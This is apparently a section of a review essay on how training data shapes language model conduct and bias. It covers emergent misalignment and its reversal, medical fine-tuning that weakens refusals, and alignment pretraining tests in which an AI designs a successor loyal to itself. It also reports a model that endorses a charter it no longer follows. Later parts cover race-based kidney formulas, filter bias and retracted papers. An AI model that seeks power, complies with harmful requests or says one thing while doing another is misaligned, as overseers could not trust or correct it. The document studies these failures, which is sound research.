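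Training on correct examples can realign a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Such quick realignment is encouraging, but it also means that a small amount of training can change a model's conduct for better or worse.

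Good advice therefore limits the damage from bad advice and can undo it. These results give no evidence that good advice makes a well-behaved model behave better, since GPT-4o already gave malicious answers only rarely and had little room to improve.

### Medical training and harmful requests

Medical models are a harder test because the models they start from sometimes comply with harmful medical requests. If sound medical content improves conduct, the medical versions should refuse more of these requests than those models do.

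Some medical models score lower on safety than the general models they were made from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in three-turn Japanese conversations that push them towards giving unethical medical help. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical model made from it, scored 4.50. The score also fell for the larger 32-billion-parameter pair, from 6.40 to 4.85.

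*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medically fine-tuned models with their starting models and found no significant overall safety benefit. UltraMedical was safer than its starting model, though worse calibrated, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used 1,100 high-risk medical questions and also found no reliable improvement. It also reports that medical training may make harmful answers easier to act on, presumably because the model knows more medicine.

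The likely cause is the form of the training examples. Those based on medical exams always pair a question with an answer, so they train the model to comply and never show it a refusal. Even harmless content can have this effect. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on school mathematics nearly quadrupled the rate at which the ordinary model complied with harmful requests.

### Text about how AI systems behave

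Another approach is to give a model text about the conduct its developers want. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns how to behave from descriptions of AI systems. The web contains many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them and then told to act as an AI assistant might predict that an AI assistant behaves this way.

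The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first received ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the corpus. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems chose the bad course in one model's documents and the good course in the other's. The documents were written as news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and research papers.

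The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. For 2,671 of the situations, the researchers had generated documents about similar ones. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any later training.

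| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations the documents did not cover. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but much less. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and explains why it rejects it. The rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining* have the same feature.

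Much of the difference remained after all four models went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. When the researchers then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%. Adding the examples only in a short stage at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

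Less predictably, the model trained on the bad examples behaved better after later training than the one trained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues' results with 4chan data suggest this may be because later training can more easily suppress a behaviour the model has learned to represent clearly.

Choosing the better of two options is a weak test of conduct, because a model may know which answer sounds responsible without acting on it. The later training was also limited, since its safety examples covered toxic or dangerous requests but not deception or power-seeking, and it included no reinforcement learning on reasoning, which leading developers now use. The early examples of good conduct also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrowly harmful data.

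### Newer tests of the same idea

Later evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments that add text about conduct between pretraining and instruction tuning. Researchers at Anthropic found that documents about the company's principles for its Claude models improved behaviour in new situations, and that some of the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason, and saw no clear improvement in realistic tests.

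Baines and colleagues then ran their own experiments on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, and another on text about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. They then trained both on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Because the assignments were consistent with either motive, the difference came from the documents.

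This motive was easy to change. The researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but when asked about it, still endorsed it about as readily as before. A developer who only interviewed the model would not notice the change.

The 2% figure makes the result sound more extreme than it is. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 favored one motive over the other, and they closely resembled the final test. Still, 190 million tokens about the charter did not outweigh them, and real training data is likely to contain some examples that conflict with a developer's stated principles.

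The model also followed rules inconsistently when it had only read about them. In another experiment, the practice examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents showed clerks applying those two clauses, and the improvement shrank when the researchers replaced these worked examples with general descriptions. Reinforcement learning further weakened the documents' effect, and some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew.

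Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once, in a simple invented world, and they note that leading companies may have better methods. But their results suggest that a model learns conduct more reliably from examples than from stated rules.

### Expert authors or content about conduct

None of these researchers trained one model on expert writing and another on the same content by other writers, so nobody has measured the effect of authorship directly. The indirect evidence suggests that expert authorship matters little. Language models wrote the moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining*, the correct advice in Wang and colleagues' study and the stories in *Alignment Pretraining*. The synthetic textbooks behind phi-1.5's low toxicity had no expert authors either.

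Longpre and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of professional text. They removed one source at a time from a large mixed corpus and pretrained a new model on the rest. If professional text made a model less toxic, removing it should have increased toxic output. Removing biomedical articles changed toxic output by −0.2%, removing other academic papers by −1.2%, and removing legal text by +0.8%. Removing books lowered it by 6.2%. A model seems to become less toxic when abusive text is absent, and adding journals to a web corpus does not remove the abusive text. Galactica's good scores on bias tests are compatible with this, because its corpus was almost entirely scientific text.

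Training on text written by people does not guarantee better values either. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless human-written text, and after 5 to 10 training steps it became mildly incoherent and misaligned. They do not say that the text caused this, and the incoherence suggests that the training disturbed the model more generally. But fine-tuning on correct answers written by GPT-4o had no such effect.

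Text about conduct has a much better record, at least in the short term. Thomson's political neutrality, for example, came mostly from training the model on a written constitution before training it on the publisher's archive. The text that worked best described a tempting or harmful course of action, showed someone rejecting it and gave the reason. Most journal articles and tax guides contain no such examples, but some professional writing does, such as disciplinary rulings and case studies in medical ethics, though these concern people rather than AI systems. Developers could test whether a model learns from such writing by training one version on disciplinary rulings and another on the same amount of ordinary case law.

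## What models inherit from professional text: bias, outdated claims and lost caveats

Professional text also preserves its authors' mistakes. Until 2021, the standard American formulas for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than White patients with the same blood test result, and reputable medical sources taught this as correct. A model can learn such a formula from medical journals alone.

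### Race in medical formulas

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, and an older one by 1.212. A result that stays below 60 for three months usually counts as chronic kidney disease. If a White patient scores 55, the 2009 formula gives a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine a score of 64, so the Black patient may not be diagnosed. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new formula without race. Lung tests had a similar adjustment, which set a lower "normal" value for Black patients.

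Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested whether chatbots repeated race-based medical claims. Four physicians wrote nine questions, some based on false beliefs about race that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. The researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, and two physicians checked every answer.

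All four models repeated debunked claims in at least some answers. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race to calculate kidney function even when the question didn't mention it. All the models gave race-based answers when asked about the lung capacity of a Black man or woman, but not when the question left out race. They also described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist. But all of them rejected the claim that White people have larger brains.

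This pattern is consistent with the errors coming partly from professional text. The claim about brains is a notorious racist myth, whereas respectable sources had presented the kidney formula as normal practice. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have corrected answers on the most sensitive topics. They couldn't trace any answer to its source because the developers don't disclose their training text.

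Medical fine-tuning did not completely remove the problem. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, on the same nine questions. The model rejected false premises about lung capacity and brain size, but some of its other answers repeated faults that Omiye and colleagues had found.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how much race changes a model's own estimates. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race, asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function, and fitted the answers to the form of the standard formula:

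eGFR = μ × min(Scr/σ, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/σ, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ [if female] × ε [if Black]

Here eGFR is the estimated kidney function, Scr is creatinine, and σ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The researchers fitted the values of the other Greek letters to each model's answers. The last one, ε, is the multiplier for Black patients.

| | Multiplier for Black patients | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
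| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| 2021 formula | none | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost the same as the one in the 2009 formula. Claude's is larger, although this version dates from October 2024, three years after the task force's recommendation. Gemini's is close to 1, so a model need not inherit the adjustment, but the experiment can't show what Google did differently. GPT-4's estimates also averaged 19 points above those of the 2021 formula, which could hide kidney disease in patients of any race, so a hospital would do better to use a calculator.

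Tests of newer models have mostly covered clinical decisions instead of the nine original questions. Doctors undertreat pain in Black patients, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 also recommended different pain treatment depending on race and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models from several developers on six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. Only the patient's race and sex varied, either stated or suggested by a name. In the main test, none of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient showed a difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings of pain severity agreed to within one point on a ten-point scale.

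The results for opioids were less precise. A smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, so the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race.

Results in radiology are similar. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in accuracy when it worked from text, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small ones. With 108 such comparisons, about five would look significant by chance if race made no difference, so these few are weak evidence of bias.

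These results are encouraging, but the pain cases test only whether a model has picked up doctors' habits. A model can treat patients equally in those cases and still use an obsolete kidney formula, the kind of specific false rule that the kidney question tests for.

### Whose writing counts as high quality

Bias can also enter when developers decide which text is good enough to include. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered web pages with a classifier that favoured text resembling books, Wikipedia and popular web articles. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish between those sources and ordinary web pages, using 240 million words of each. The filter then gave any new text a probability of being "high quality".

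They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. These articles belong to one genre but come from places that differ in wealth and education. On average, the filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

Each factor had a modest effect by itself. With the other factors held constant, a school in a fully urban county scored 6.9 percentage points higher than one in a fully rural county, and each doubling of local home values added 1 point. The combined differences can be larger. The fitted equation puts a school in a fully urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees, about 12 points ahead of one in a fully rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 20% have degrees (6.9 points for location, 3.0 for home values and 2.4 for education). But all the factors in the equation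 explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Topic had a larger effect on individual articles. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

The filter did not favour accurate text. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. An unreliable outlet can write in the style of a newspaper. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. A developer who uses such a filter to make a model more truthful is therefore selecting for something other than accuracy.

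Newer filters have similar problems. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality. They found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, than the English typical of White Americans. African American Language appeared in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational value.

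These figures are rough because the software that identified the documents was built for tweets. Native speakers who checked a sample from another corpus, C4, found identifiable features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The native speakers thought that about half of the texts with such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating Black speech in advertisements. A corpus can therefore include too little text from a community and also misrepresent how its members speak.

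C4's developers removed pages containing words from a block list, which reduced the share of texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped. But the filter also removed ordinary uses of the language, and the speakers still considered more than a quarter of the remaining texts inappropriate.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that filters and guardrails, which block unwanted content while a model is in use, flag too many mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. These audits didn't test models trained on the filtered text, so they don't show how much harm the missing text causes. Still, a medical or legal model may misunderstand patients or clients whose way of speaking was rare in its training data.

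### Retracted papers and replaced guidelines

Even a carefully chosen corpus goes out of date. When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper online with a notice, but earlier copies don't have the notice, and later articles may still cite the paper. A model trained on these texts can learn the paper's claims without any indication that the journal has retracted it.

Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to judge the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns, repeating the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and the model gave most of the papers high scores. When the researchers asked whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, the model agreed about two thirds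 of the time. Some of the claims may be true, since journals also retract papers for misconduct or faulty procedures, but a careful answer would mention that the source had been withdrawn. The test covered one small model, and a tool that checks retraction notices could do better.

Guidelines also change, and *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of earlier reviews, lists conflict with current guidelines among the problems researchers report. Some benchmarks reward outdated answers. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) audited the 55 medical calculators in the MedCalc-Bench Verified benchmark and raised concerns about 16, including four that newer guidelines have replaced. One of the four is the older kidney formula, with its multiplier of 1.212 for Black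 patients. The benchmark scores the old formula's result as correct, so training a model to do well on it also trains the model to apply the multiplier.

The audit was preliminary and relied on one reviewer. Whether a formula is outdated can also depend on the country. A common score for stroke risk adds a point for women. European guidelines dropped this point in 2024, but American guidelines from 2023 keep it. A medical corpus may correctly include both versions, so a model has to use each one only where and when it applies. Legal corpora have the same problem with overruled cases.

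### Whether experts' caution survives

Good expert writing often states how far a finding applies, but a model can leave this out when it summarises the text. If a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in the 200 adults who took it, a summary may say the drug "reduces pain". That wording applies the finding to people the trial did not study, even though it contains no invented numbers.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this kind of change. Most models made broader claims than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.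 Better sources can't prevent this kind of error, because the model introduces it when it summarises them.

Climate reports allow a more direct test because their authors state how confident they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, labels many of its statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them. They measured overconfidence by numbering the levels from 0 to 3 and subtracting the experts' average from the model's.

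| | Correct labels | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |
| Small classifier trained on IPCC statements | 53.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.44 |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% | – |

Random guessing would get 25% right, so the best model without search was only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. All but one of the general models overestimated the experts' confidence on average, two of them only slightly, and the overestimates were largest for statements with low or medium confidence. Part of this is unavoidable, because any wrong guess about a low-confidence statement must be too high, but the averages also suggest overconfidence.

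The classifier's result supports curation. The classifier had only 355 million parameters, but after training on thousands of other labelled IPCC statements, it did better than every general model that didn't use search. Expert text can therefore teach a model to recognise expert caution when the text states that caution explicitly, but most journals don't attach such labels to their claims.

Some of this skill may come from noticing certain words. OpenAI's o3 answered with a short program that looked for terms such as "very likely" and "suggest". The program labelled 40.7% of the statements correctly, which was better than the non-experts did, even though it used no knowledge of the climate.

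Lacombe and colleagues take the much higher scores with search as evidence that access to information matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, so a search can find the original statement and its label. That helps someone check a known claim, but it doesn't show that the models can weigh evidence on a question the IPCC has not assessed.

More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. A short reasoning budget raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.7% to 45.0%, but a longer one lowered it to 35.7%, and the longest brought it back to 41.7%. The test had 300 statements, so chance could explain the initial gain. The model's overconfidence grew from 6% to 21% as the budget rose from zero to 384 tokens. On another test, which asked how strongly experts believed various substances cause cancer, reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%.

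### Auditing and correcting a corpus

Supporters of curation can reply that the web is biased too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a minority of active users writes most web content, and that Western, educated and rich populations are overrepresented among them. A curated corpus at least has a list of sources, so someone can check them, record their dates and remove those that experts have withdrawn. This is hardly possible with billions of web pages.

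Professions do correct their own texts. In 2023, after the kidney formula changed, European and American lung specialists endorsed equations that average across racial groups. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites estimates that the new equations make it easier to recognise lung disease in Black patients. It also reports that some researchers warn that removing race from a formula can worsen disparities if race helped to predict risk. Experts may therefore disagree about what counts as a correction, and someone has to decide which version to include in the corpus.

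A correction doesn't automatically reach a model that has already been trained. Its developers have to train it again, and fine-tuning on new facts can make the model less accurate on old ones. Grounding answers in a library of documents makes updates easier, because a publisher can replace a document and the next answer can use the new version.

An experiment by Ocampo Osorio and colleagues shows the potential benefit. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write a short program for each of the 1,100 medical calculations. The model got 44.7% right when it had to recall the formula and find the patient's values in the notes, and 90.5% right when the researchers supplied both. Because they supplied them together, the experiment doesn't show how much the formula alone helped.

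The model was just as reliable with outdated formulas, giving the answer the benchmark expected in 90% of cases on the four calculators that guidelines have replaced. Supplying a formula makes a model follow it more closely, so an error in the library carries over directly into the answers. The researchers checked all 55 of their original formula texts and found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, including 10 that could not produce the benchmark's answer. They corrected the texts and ran the tests again. This was possible because there were only 55 texts and each had a known answer to check against, which court opinions and journal articles rarely have.

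A model can also misread an up-to-date document, as Ask Practical Law AI did with articles about the change in abortion law. The experience with race-based formulas suggests testing the model's answers as well as its library. A developer could list the claims that experts have recently withdrawn, ask the model about each one several times, and repeat the test after every update. Omiye and colleagues needed only nine questions, each asked five times, to find problems, some of which appeared in only a few of the five attempts.

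### Measuring the loss of variety

Specialised training may also narrow the range of a model's answers. When doctors have different biases, a colleague may notice one doctor's unusual decisions. If many hospitals use the same model, its bias affects all of them, and there may be no contrasting decisions to expose it.

The patients that models invent show some narrowing. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 short cases covering 18 medical conditions, then compared the patients' race with published US statistics. For the typical condition, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by 44% and DeepSeek-R1 by 31%. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of cases that the researchers compared were near-duplicates, so a test of varied wording would have missed the lack of variety in the patients.

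One possible cause is that medical texts tend to mention race when a disease is more common in one group, so a model may turn a difference in risk into a stereotype. Students who learn from such cases could overlook the disease in other patients. But both models are general-purpose, so the study doesn't show whether training on medical text makes the problem worse.

There is little evidence on specialised training itself. Lee and colleagues' large model wrote less varied text after extra training on Wikipedia, but this may be partly because its words were chosen less randomly.

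Researchers could measure variety directly by asking a model the same question many times, before and after specialised training, and grouping the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers that take position i, a simple measure is

V = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

V measures how varied a model's answers are, and equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each position's share of the answers. It is 1 if every answer takes the same position, and 3 if three positions are equally common. Suppose courts disagree on a legal question, and the starting model gives the majority rule in 60 of 100 answers, a minority rule in 30 and a third view in 10. V is then 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2. If training on court opinions changes the split to 90, 8 and 2, V falls to about 1.2.

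A fall in V would be welcome for the kidney formula, as long as the model settled on the current version. For the disputed legal question, it could mean that a lawyer no longer hears about the argument a client needs. That same change would appear as a rise in accuracy from 60% to 90% on a multiple-choice test that treats the majority rule as the correct answer.
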